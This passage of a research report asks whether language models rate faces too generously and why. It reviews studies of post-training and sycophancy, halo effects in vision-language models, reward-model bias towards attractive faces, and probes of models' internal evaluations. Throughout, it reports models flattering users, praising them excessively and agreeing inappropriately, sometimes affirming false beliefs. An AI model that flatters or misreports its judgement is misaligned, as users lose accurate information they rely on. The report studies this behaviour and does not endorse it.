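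Habit, expectation and an awkward answer format can therefore make a model's answer differ from its internal state. Post-training may well make answers kinder, but a probe being more accurate than the answer isn't evidence of this. Li and colleagues studied only models that had been through post-training and didn't compare them with earlier versions, so the models' preference for colour could have started before or during post-training. The small Qwen model that answered yes to every logic problem already tended to answer yes before post-training.

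Post-training could also bias the ratings without producing this kind of gap. If it raised every rating by the same amount, the order of the faces would stay the same, and Li and colleagues' method would show no loss because it compares only rank correlations.

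## Does training teach models to rate people's looks more kindly?

The usual explanation for generous ratings is post-training. According to this argument, post-training teaches models to give the answers people prefer, and people prefer agreeable ones. A model that learns to be agreeable about people's essays and business plans would then be agreeable about their faces too.

Most of the evidence concerns this agreeableness, or sycophancy, in text. *ELEPHANT* (2025) describes a social form of it, in which a model excessively protects the user's self-image by affirming it or by avoiding anything that would challenge it. A flattering rating of a selfie would be a clear case. *Social desirability bias* is a related tendency to give whatever answer makes a good impression, whoever is asking.

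### Do people reward agreeable answers?

Training seems to teach models to rate people's looks more kindly, at least slightly. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research, including a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. In that study, the 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants preferred and trusted the validating assistants, even though the validation made participants less willing to repair a conflict.

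The preference is weaker in the data developers use for training, where people choose the better of several answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far each answer leaned towards the user's position. The table shows how the preferred answer compared with the alternative.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) |
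|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap was often largest where the user was right, so part of it is a preference for correct answers. Unsupported claims that users make about themselves are the category closest to questions about one's looks. Only Community Alignment had enough of these claims to measure. The gap for them was −7.7 points, so its annotators leaned against the more agreeable answer.

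People may also like warmth without liking flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that excitement in a model's replies was associated with positive impressions of the model, but obsequiousness was not. A user with an ordinary face might therefore prefer an accurate 5 to a flattering 7.

### What a reward for kindness would do to a rating

Even a slight preference can matter, because training keeps pushing a model towards whatever earns more reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of the drift depends on the covariance between agreement and reward in the model's answers before RLHF.

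The same reasoning works for ratings. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving far from the original model. If $p(y)$ is the original probability of the rating $y$ and $R(y)$ is its reward, the ideal result of training is

$$p'(y) \propto p(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

For small rewards, the average rating changes by about $\text{Cov}(y, R)/\beta$. Ratings therefore drift upwards only if higher ratings tend to earn more.

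Suppose training rewards ratings of 1 to 3 less than ratings of 4 to 7, enough to make the lower ratings a quarter as likely, relative to the higher ones, as they were before. The expected rating of Face A, from the start of this report, rises from 4.85 to 5.02. For a plainer face, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05 on the ratings 1 to 5, the expected rating rises from 2.80 to 3.40. The gap between the two faces shrinks from 2.05 to 1.62. Commercial models also give higher ratings in a narrower range, although other causes could produce the same pattern.

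Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rewards can make a small model more agreeable. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on scores from an AI judge that prioritised the value, and another on scores from a judge that prioritised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained towards the opposites. The rate was higher for all 20 values. But the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

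Stronger training has larger effects. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad.

Reward models can also learn preferences about looks. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds that models trained to score AI-generated pictures tend to favour attractive faces, as human raters do. Favouring attractive faces is different from rating everyone's looks kindly.

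### Which stage of training makes models agreeable?

Developers usually begin post-training by having the model imitate example answers, and later train it on people's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three small open language models. The table shows their results for social sycophancy, as the percentage of responses that a judge model classified as sycophantic.

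| Model | Before post-training | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Nearly all of the increase occurred before preference training. Across this test and two others, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

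Agreement with a user's stated opinions also rose between the original and the final models, but the final models were less likely than the original ones to abandon a correct answer under pressure (43% against 66% for SmolLM3). Rating a face is more like the tests of opinion and social advice, since there is no correct answer to defend.

Some of the jump may come from the format. The original models had to continue a plain question-and-answer text, and some of their responses were malformed, although Yang and colleagues counted only the coherent ones. There is also less reason for the continuation of a web page to be comforting than for a reply to a person.

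Human preferences may still be part of the cause. Other companies' models wrote many of the example answers used for imitation, and those models had been through preference training. In the preference data for all three models, the chosen answers were also slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as measured by a direction in the models' internal states. But training used 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples as preference examples. So post-training appears to make models more validating, but perhaps mostly because they copy other validating models.

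### Weighing honesty against kindness

Someone can judge a thing accurately and still describe it kindly. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tell the model the speaker's private judgement and ask what the speaker would say. For example, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The expert privately gives it two stars out of five, and the model chooses the expert's reply from eight options, such as "not amazing".

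To interpret the choices, Murthy and colleagues use a formula that Yoon and colleagues developed for polite speech in people. In slightly simplified notation, the value of saying $u$ when the private judgement is $s$ stars is

$$U(u; s) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \log P(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, E[s \mid u] + \omega_{\text{pre}} \log P(\varphi \mid u)$$

The first term is high if the listener can work out the true number of stars from the words. The second is the number of stars the listener will expect, on the assumption that more stars feel better. The third concerns the impression the speaker makes, where $\varphi$ is the balance between informativeness (1) and kindness (0) that the speaker wants to project. The three $\omega$ values weight these terms. The speaker chooses each option with a probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha U)$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the speaker favor the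 best option more strongly.

This invented example uses three replies about the two-star cake, with $\alpha = 3$ and no weight on the third term. The last three columns give the probability of each reply for different weights on information and feelings.

| Reply | Chance that the listener infers two stars | Stars the listener expects | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
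|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.50 | 1.80 | 74% | 31% | 2% |
| "not amazing" | 0.25 | 2.75 | 25% | 46% | 14% |
| "good" | 0.05 | 3.90 | 1% | 23% | 84% |

With equal weights, "not amazing" has a value of $0.5\ln(0.25) + 0.5(2.75) \approx 0.68$. That is higher than "bad" (0.55) or "good" (0.45), because "not amazing" spares the baker's feelings without hiding too much. The speaker thinks the cake deserves two stars in every column, and only the report changes, as it would in a model with a trained reporting bias.

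Murthy and colleagues fitted the formula to commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By default, the models leaned towards being informative. Versions that reasoned before answering had a $\varphi$ about 0.2 higher than those that didn't. Telling the models to make someone feel good sharply lowered both $\varphi$ and the weight on information. People trying to make someone feel good also project more kindness than people trying to inform, but the difference is smaller ($\varphi$ of 0.37 against 0.49).

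The researchers also followed two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through preference training. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. After training on HH-RLHF, the models put more weight on the listener's feelings than after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or training method. Both models could already follow instructions before this training, so these runs don't cover the stage where Yang and colleagues saw the largest jump.

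The formula requires a known private judgement, and nobody knows a model's private judgement of a face. It also requires a listener. Grandas and colleagues asked for ratings "on standard psychological scales" and did not suggest that the person in the photograph would see them. A model that sensibly weighed honesty against kindness would have had little reason to be kind, so any kindness that raised the ratings was habitual.

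### From kind answers to kind ratings

Nobody seems to have compared the same model's face ratings before and after post-training in a published study, so no study isolates training as the cause of generous ratings.

The closest comparison is with how models rate themselves. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gave models personality and values questionnaires before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and both times calculated the ratings from the probabilities of the numbered options. Scores for benevolence, concern for everyone's welfare and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. Training can therefore shift numerical ratings, as well as wording, in a socially desirable direction.

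The skew persists in newer models. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 4.27 out of 5 for agreeableness, almost the same as GPT-3.5 (4.24) and well above the human average of 3.66. It scored 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04 for people. But an assistant trained to be calm and helpful may be describing itself accurately.

That explanation is less convincing for survey answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) asked three models to answer as members of the American public would, and all three gave socially desirable answers more weight than real respondents did.

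The format of the question matters too. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models answer a personality questionnaire in the roles of 50 invented people, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. The answers shifted a lot when the models rated one statement at a time, but much less when they had to compare two equally desirable statements. Because the models were told to make a good impression, the study doesn't show how much they shift their answers by default. But it suggests that a 1–7 scale leaves more room for kindness than a choice between two faces, where favoring one person means ranking the other lower.

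Models learn to rate during post-training, and a before-and-after test with faces would have to account for this. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) asked models to judge texts against written criteria. A 12-billion-parameter model without post-training gave varied scores but failed the study's basic check in all three tasks, while its post-trained version passed. Higher ratings of faces after post-training could therefore reflect kindness or just a better grasp of the scale.

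There is little evidence from images. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested six small vision-language models on scoring pictures of fantasy characters. It classified 6.0% to 22.3% of each model's evaluations as sycophantic, meaning that they gave a high score with little support. Fantasy characters have no feelings to protect, and the smallest model had the highest rate, so poor vision may explain some of these scores. All six models had been through post-training, so the results offer no comparison with models that hadn't.

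Refusals are the clearest sign that post-training affects judgements of looks in particular. A model that declines to rate faces has presumably learned to treat such requests as sensitive. But the refusals can't have raised the averages much. In the main study by Grandas and colleagues, only Claude refused, on 10 of its 612 calls. Counting all ten as ratings of 1 would lower Claude's average of 4.53 by only about 0.06. If caution raised the ratings, it did so in the answers the models gave.

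#### When the face is the user's own

If training makes models rate looks more kindly, the effect should be strongest when the user is the person in the photograph. No published test seems to have shown a model the same face and varied only whether the user claims it as their own.

Research on praise in text suggests that the difference could be large. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, estimated how much praise a user's contribution deserved, given its quality and the user's expected ability, and counted only praise beyond that amount. Excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

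The averages don't show how much the rate varied by topic. For Claude, it was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. Rating looks is more like moral reasoning in that neither has an answer key. But *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that excessive praise and excessive agreement are separate behaviours, so a high rate of one is weak evidence about the other, and rating someone's looks on a scale is not quite either.

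Information about the user can also change a model's answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a question and compared 14 models' answers with and without it. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A chatbot that stores information about its user might therefore rate that user's selfie more kindly than the London photographs, which Grandas and colleagues submitted without any such information.

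### Other causes of high ratings

Models may avoid the ends of a scale even when there is nobody to please. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) had models score drawings of clocks, a common test for dementia, on a six-level scale. The models scored the worst drawings too high and the best too low.

Compression towards the midpoint can explain part of the pattern for faces, but not much of the higher average. People rated the London faces 0.98 points below the midpoint on average. If a model shrinks every distance from the midpoint by a fraction $c$, the average rises by $0.98c$. The models compress ratings by roughly 15% to 40%, which would add only 0.15 to 0.4 points, far less than the actual gap. Compression also can't move an average from below the midpoint to above it, where all the models' averages are. A habit of answering 5 would explain the higher average better, but the habit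 itself would still need explaining.

The models might instead have learned a lower standard for an "average" face from badly lit snapshots. But the celebrity and stock photographs in the training data should raise that standard, and nobody can say whether it ends up higher or lower without knowing the mix of photographs.

Good studio lighting could explain the gap only if a good photograph raises models' ratings more than people's, since people rated the same photographs. That is plausible, because small open models mix up technical quality with colour and aesthetic appeal. All the London photographs have the same lighting, so this effect would raise every face's rating by a similar amount and leave the order unchanged.

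Like chatbots, some face-rating websites give high ratings. Grandas and colleagues cite a study by Goshtasbi and colleagues (2024) in which five such websites all scored computer-generated faces of White women higher than a panel of trainee surgeons did. Companies that sell face ratings have their own reasons to flatter customers, but the similarity could mean that something other than chat training contributes to chatbots' high ratings.

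Language models don't rate everything generously, either. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), GPT models read fans' comments about an experience and predicted the ratings the fans had given. The predictions were too low by 0.8 to 1.2 points on average. A general tendency to give high numbers would have made them too high. Politeness might not have had that effect, because the models were predicting the fans' opinions and a low prediction wouldn't offend anyone.

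The models' smaller gender gap is harder to explain by scale use or photography. Compressing the ratings by 15% to 40% would reduce the human gap of 0.65 points to between 0.39 and 0.55, still well above the models' 0.1 to 0.2. The rest could come from post-training that discourages models from treating groups differently, or from web captions that praise men's and women's looks more equally than the London raters did.

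## Do models use attractiveness when they are not asked about it?

If a model is shown two versions of the same portrait, one of them retouched, and more often says the person looks confident in the retouched version, the person's looks have affected its answer to a question that wasn't about looks. A habit of giving kind ratings can't easily explain this, because nobody asked for a rating. The model's internal states must contain some information that goes with attractiveness and affects what it does, whatever it says when asked directly about looks. The test also works on commercial models, since it needs only their answers.

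People also credit good-looking strangers with unrelated good qualities such as intelligence. Psychologists have long studied this behaviour and call it the *attractiveness halo effect*.

### A beauty filter and 91 questions

Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, looked for a halo effect in seven open vision-language models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. They used photographs of 462 people and a copy of each photograph with a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. For every picture, they asked each model 91 two-choice questions, such as whether the person was confident or insecure, a doctor or a nurse, wealthy or poor. Because the order of the options can affect a model's answer, they asked each question in four versions, with three random seeds per version, and recorded the share of the 12 answers that chose a given option. They counted an effect if the shares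 for the original and filtered pictures differed significantly at the 0.01 level.

Gulati and colleagues report in their abstract an effect in 86.2% of the scenarios on average, but the figures for the individual models range from 79.1% to 90.1% and average 83.8%. Chance would produce about one effect in 91 scenarios. Thirty-three of the questions contrasted a good trait with a bad one, and the filter had a significant effect on 92.6% of these (94.8% according to the abstract). In all but four of those cases, it made the good trait more likely.

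These percentages don't show how large the effects were. Suppose the share of "confident" answers has a standard deviation of 0.3 across faces. With 462 faces in each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about

$$0.3\sqrt{\frac{2}{462}} \approx 0.02$$

so a shift of about 5 percentage points would be significant. A filter that raised "confident" from 60% to 65% of answers would count the same as one that raised it to 95%.

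In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 faces, changed one feature at a time, and asked six open models to make 25 judgements of each picture. Averaged over all the judgements, makeup raised the share of favourable answers by about 4 percentage points, and skin irregularities such as acne lowered it by about 2. Judgements of whether someone was honest, loyal or trustworthy hardly changed. The halo effect in these small models may be widespread but not strong, although a beauty filter could have a larger effect because it changes many features at once.

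### What else the filter changes

Both versions of a photograph show the same person with the same clothes, expression and background. So a difference in the answers can't come from the attractive people in the sample being better dressed or belonging to a different ethnic group.

But the filter changes more than attractiveness. *What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same pictures, describes how the filter alters the skin tone, eyes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips. The filter also makes people look younger. A model might therefore be responding to youth or smooth skin.

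The ratings from that study's 2,748 participants allow a rough check on how much attractiveness explains the changes in people's other ratings. The filter raised the faces' average attractiveness from 3.57 to 5.01 out of 7. Among the unfiltered faces, each extra point of attractiveness went with 0.30 more points of perceived intelligence, so the predicted rise in perceived intelligence is 1.44 × 0.30, or 0.43 points. The table compares such predictions with the actual changes, calculated from the published regression lines.

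| Trait | Rise predicted from attractiveness | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Sociability | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Happiness | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For intelligence and trustworthiness, the higher attractiveness is enough to account for the whole rise. For sociability and happiness, about a quarter of the rise must come from something else, perhaps a change around the eyes or lips that looks like a slight smile. The predictions are imperfect because they come from comparing different people, and the more attractive people were also younger on average. The same calculation for a model would need the model's own attractiveness ratings of all the pictures.

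### Character from a face

Commercial models also judge people by their faces. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, ran 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. In most trials, the model had to choose between two computer-generated faces. Earlier researchers had made these faces by altering the same base face in small steps, so that it looked more or less competent, or more or less trustworthy, to people.

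The table shows how often each model chose the face that looks more competent to people. In the last column, the model was recommending someone to run a university, receive an investment or manage the user's retirement savings.

| Model | Who is more competent? | Whom should we choose? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

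GPT-4o also picked the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time when asked who was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster. The researchers had dropped questions that the model refused to answer in a pilot. When shown pairs of rhesus macaques, it picked the monkey that people had rated nicer as the more trustworthy one in 66% of trials. It is unlikely to have learned this from labelled pictures of monkeys, so it was probably applying something more general about faces.

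These faces were not designed to vary in attractiveness, and in the human study, attractiveness explained only 18% of the variation in trustworthiness among the unfiltered faces. The experiments are still relevant because they show that commercial models' humanlike impressions of faces affect their other decisions.

The percentages may overstate the bias. Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would choose the more competent-looking face about 63% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. But in a forced choice, a rater who detects a tiny difference every time will choose the same face 100% of the time. Under the usual model of paired comparisons, a rater who saw the same differences as people, but with a little over a quarter of the noise, would reach 88%. People's noise includes their disagreements with one another, which a single model doesn't have. The researchers also told the models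 to rely on instinct when uncertain, and caution that other prompts might give different results.

One detail does look like an effect of reporting. Across the four experiments on character traits, GPT-4o chose the expected face about 80% of the time for positive words and 72% for negative ones. Deciding who is less competent requires the same comparison as deciding who is more competent, so at least part of this difference probably comes from how the model answers. Lehr and colleagues compare the difference to people's reluctance to say unkind things. However, some negative words, such as "aggressive" and "careless", were not exact opposites of the positive ones and may have had a weaker connection with the faces.

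The models judge faces readily but are more cautious about race and gender. Lehr and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4o associated men with male-dominated professions but did not rate male candidates higher for those jobs. They conclude that developers have trained models to avoid particular well-known biases, but not to avoid judging people on irrelevant grounds in general. They didn't test race or gender themselves, so the contrast is between different tasks in different studies. If they are right, training could easily change how a model rates looks without changing how looks influence its other decisions.

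### Better-looking people, better pictures

Developers of image generators often use a reward model, which scores a picture on how much people would like it and how well it fits the request. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, researchers at the University of Southampton edited 100 portraits, strengthening or weakening one of 40 attributes at a time, and correlated the strength of each edit with the score.

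"Attractive" was the attribute that correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five reward models (0.49 to 0.68), and it ranked fourth in the other, ImageReward (0.30). It wasn't among the top five attributes for either of two comparison models that had not been trained on people's preferences between generated pictures. One of those was CLIP, which many of the reward models were built from. The researchers therefore attribute the bias to training on human preferences.

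If so, preference training can make a model harsher on plain faces as well as kinder to them. An image scorer learns which faces people like to look at, rather than which remarks about faces they like to read, as a chatbot does. When the researchers asked one image generator for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then optimised the results for a reward model's score, the average attractiveness, estimated by another network, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a 0 to 1 scale.

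The edits may exaggerate how much attractiveness affects scores across different people. Only one reward model had trained partly on real photographs, and its scores for such pictures correlated with human beauty labels at only 0.35. Attractiveness is also hard to separate from youth here, since making a face younger raised one model's scores almost as reliably as making it more attractive.

People have the same bias. The researchers asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image quality. The effect was larger when they were told to follow their aesthetic preference. They rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so liking a picture could have raised its attractiveness rating.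 In simulated contests based on these rankings, attractive AI-generated faces beat less attractive real ones about two times in three (a lead of about 124 Elo points).

### Implicit and explicit measures

Psychologists can measure an attitude *explicitly*, by asking people for their opinion, or *implicitly*, by inferring it from something else they do. The best-known implicit measure, the Implicit Association Test, times how quickly people pair groups with words. Someone who sincerely believes in equality may still be quicker to pair a disadvantaged group with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones.

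Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted this approach to eight language models that work with text. On one standard test of explicit bias, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of the ambiguous questions. The researchers then gave models a list of words and asked them to write the name of one of two groups next to each. They scored the result as

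$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a, A)}{N(a)} + \frac{N(b, B)}{N(b)} - 1$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of words the model paired with group $a$, and $N(a, A)$ is how many of those fit the stereotype of that group. In one response, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven school subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" with seven, five of them in science and mathematics. The bias is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43, where 0 would mean no bias and 1 a complete one.

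The models' associations matched 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4's associations also predicted its decisions, such as which of two invented people should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Each additional unit of association bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7.

GPT-4 was less biased when it assessed one person at a time than when it had to choose between two. Studies that collect a separate rating for each face may therefore use the format that reveals the least bias. *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast with pictures. Older vision-language models did fairly well on direct questions involving race and gender, but their descriptions of people and the forms they filled in contained stereotypes.

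The comparison with human attitudes has limits. Bai and colleagues warn that an indirect measure doesn't show whether anything is conscious or unconscious, in models or in people, and that researchers still debate how well implicit measures predict behaviour. Models also talk about race and attractiveness differently. A model that passes a test of explicit racial bias declines to favour anyone, whereas commercial models rate faces generously but still give better-looking faces higher scores.

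### Is there a hidden rating?

A halo effect can't show that a model's ratings are inflated. It has the same limitation as the ratings themselves, because it depends only on differences between faces. Suppose a model rates a plain face 4 out of 7, then describes the person as insecure. If every internal value were 1.5 points higher, and the model also required 1.5 points more before it called someone confident, its answers would be the same. The description therefore can't show whether the internal value for the plain face is 2.5, which would make the rating inflated, or 4, which would match it.

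A model may not form a separate rating of attractiveness. If web pages often pair smooth skin and bright eyes with words like "successful", a model can learn to connect those features with the word directly. Lehr and colleagues think the models most likely learned their character judgements from people's written descriptions of one another, although labelled photographs could also have contributed.

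Systems that never rate anyone's looks can have the same bias. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) examined 26,400 faces from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that the generators systematically associate attractiveness with positive attributes. An image generator only makes pictures, so it gives no stated rating that could be kinder than its internal associations. The reward models output only a score for the picture, and attractiveness visibly affects that score.

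If a model used a shared internal value for attractiveness, facial features should affect different ratings in the same proportions. For example, if makeup changed "confident" twice as much as clear skin did, it should also change "wealthy" twice as much. Separate associations need not keep these proportions. But people's judgements of the filtered faces don't keep them exactly either, even though people do evaluate looks: happiness and sociability rose more than attractiveness predicts. Uneven proportions in a model's ratings would therefore show that features can affect ratings in other ways, but not that the model doesn't evaluate attractiveness.

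An association also becomes more like an evaluation as it becomes more general. In the seven open models, the filter favoured nearly every good trait over its opposite, which a single link between "confident" and smooth skin wouldn't explain. If the same features make a model more likely to use almost any favourable word, including "attractive", their effect is already much like that of an evaluation. Concealment would also require the model to represent a low evaluation that training keeps out of its answer. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own responses for bias, it mostly failed to find any. That fits a learned association better than a withheld judgement, although a model withholding a judgement might have answered the same way.

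## Can a model report an evaluation of its own?

A user could take a model's answer of "5" to mean "people find this face attractive", "I rate it 5" or "my internal state values it highly". A model can be right about what people find attractive without having a view of its own, as a pollster can. "I rate it 5" is barely a claim, since giving the rating makes it true. "My internal state values it highly" is a claim about the model, and it is false if the model has no such state or has one that values the face little.

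Only the claim about the internal state requires self-knowledge. It also requires the model to have a state that works as an evaluation, not just as a description of the face or of other people's taste.

### Do models contain evaluations?

A probe fitted to people's scores may succeed by adding up descriptions, such as lighting and colour. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) started instead from the model's own choices. They call a representation *evaluative* if it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, calling an ice cream good is an evaluation, while calling it cold is a description.

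They showed two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of text tasks and let the model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, coding, fiction and harmful requests. From the choices, they estimated a utility $\mu$ for every task. In a simple model of this kind, the probability of choosing task $i$ over task $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi(\mu_i - \mu_j)$$

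where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Two tasks with equal utilities each win half the time, and a task with a lead of 1 wins 84% of the time.

Gilg and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's internal state at the end of the request, and called the probe's weights the *preference vector*. For new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For tasks on a topic left entirely out of the fitting, the correlations were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

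Such a probe could still be decoding a description. If a model avoids harmful tasks, for example, a probe that detects harmfulness will predict its choices well. Gilg and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and changed Gemma's preferences by telling it to play an evil character. They compared the preference vector with a probe on a separate text encoder, which makes no choices. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average score for harmless tasks on the same topics.

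| Probe | Default assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference vector's scores reversed along with the character's preferences, but the text encoder's did not. In both models, the vector's scores also tracked smaller changes in preferences. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", changes in the vector's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices.

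In Gemma, the vector also affects those choices. Gilg and colleagues scaled it to 6% of the states' average size, then added it to the states for one task and subtracted it from the states for the other. The model chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction had no effect. The same method did not work in Qwen, so the evidence that the vector affects choices comes from one model.

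Preferring one task to another is also different from judging beauty. A model could prefer describing a plain face to describing a handsome one, perhaps because the plain one gives it more to write about. The vector may not be specific to preferences, since true statements score well above false ones on it.

*The Value Axis* (2026) reports that training a model to prefer certain words raised their value along another internal direction, although the training never targeted that direction. But here too, the change could reflect how confident the model is that it's on the right track rather than how desirable the words are.

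This suggests that post-training can change a model's internal values as well as its answers. Training that rewarded kind remarks about faces might also raise the model's internal evaluation of those faces. Its generous ratings would then accurately reflect that evaluation.

### Emotion concepts

Commercial models contain related representations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, can examine its models' internal states. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, its researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal states across the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave one vector per emotion.

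They then asked the model to choose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when their descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71), and lower when they activated the "hostile" vector more strongly (−0.74).

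Steering with "blissful" on the descriptions of half of the activities raised their scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a lead of $D$ points wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

so "blissful" would turn an even contest into a win 77% of the time, and "hostile" would turn it into a win only 15% of the time. Across 35 emotions, vectors that correlated more strongly with preferences also changed them more when the researchers steered with them.

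Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns *functional emotions* and stress that they don't imply subjective experience. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, including the emotions of users and fictional characters, rather than a lasting mood of the model's.

Decoding an evaluation of a selfie just before the model answers could be misleading. In eight conversations, the researchers compared the activity of emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and at the start of the reply. The "loving" vector was more active at the start of the reply in every conversation, whatever the user felt. The emotion vectors also predicted the reply's tone better there than at the end of the user's message (with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59). A positive state at the start of the reply could therefore mean that the model is about to be kind, and reveal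 little about how it evaluates the face.

Neither Gilg and colleagues nor Sofroniew and colleagues tested how models judge beauty or pictures. Their results make it plausible that a model has something like an evaluation of a face, because models have evaluations of other things, and those evaluations affect what they choose.

### Whose evaluation is it?

If a model's evaluation reverses when it plays a different character, or persona, it is unclear what "I" means in "I rate it 5". Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant with six other personas. The assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the evil persona's, so using one to predict the other would be worse than chance. Yet the preference vector fitted to the assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24 when applied to the model's internal states as it played that persona.

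Steering with the assistant's vector also worked for every persona. On average, it moved the rate at which they chose the steered task from about 5% to 95%. The personas therefore seem to share part of the mechanism behind their preferences, even though they prefer different things. However, probes did not transfer between the default assistant and a version of Qwen that the researchers had trained to be a sadist, rather than only asked to play one.

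Suppose a model politely rates a face 5, and the user dislikes the answer and asks it to respond as a brutally honest casting director. The model then rates the same face 3. The new role may have changed the internal value as well as the answer, so each rating could be a faithful report of the evaluation made in that role. The lower rating therefore does not necessarily show that the model was hiding its real opinion when it answered 5.

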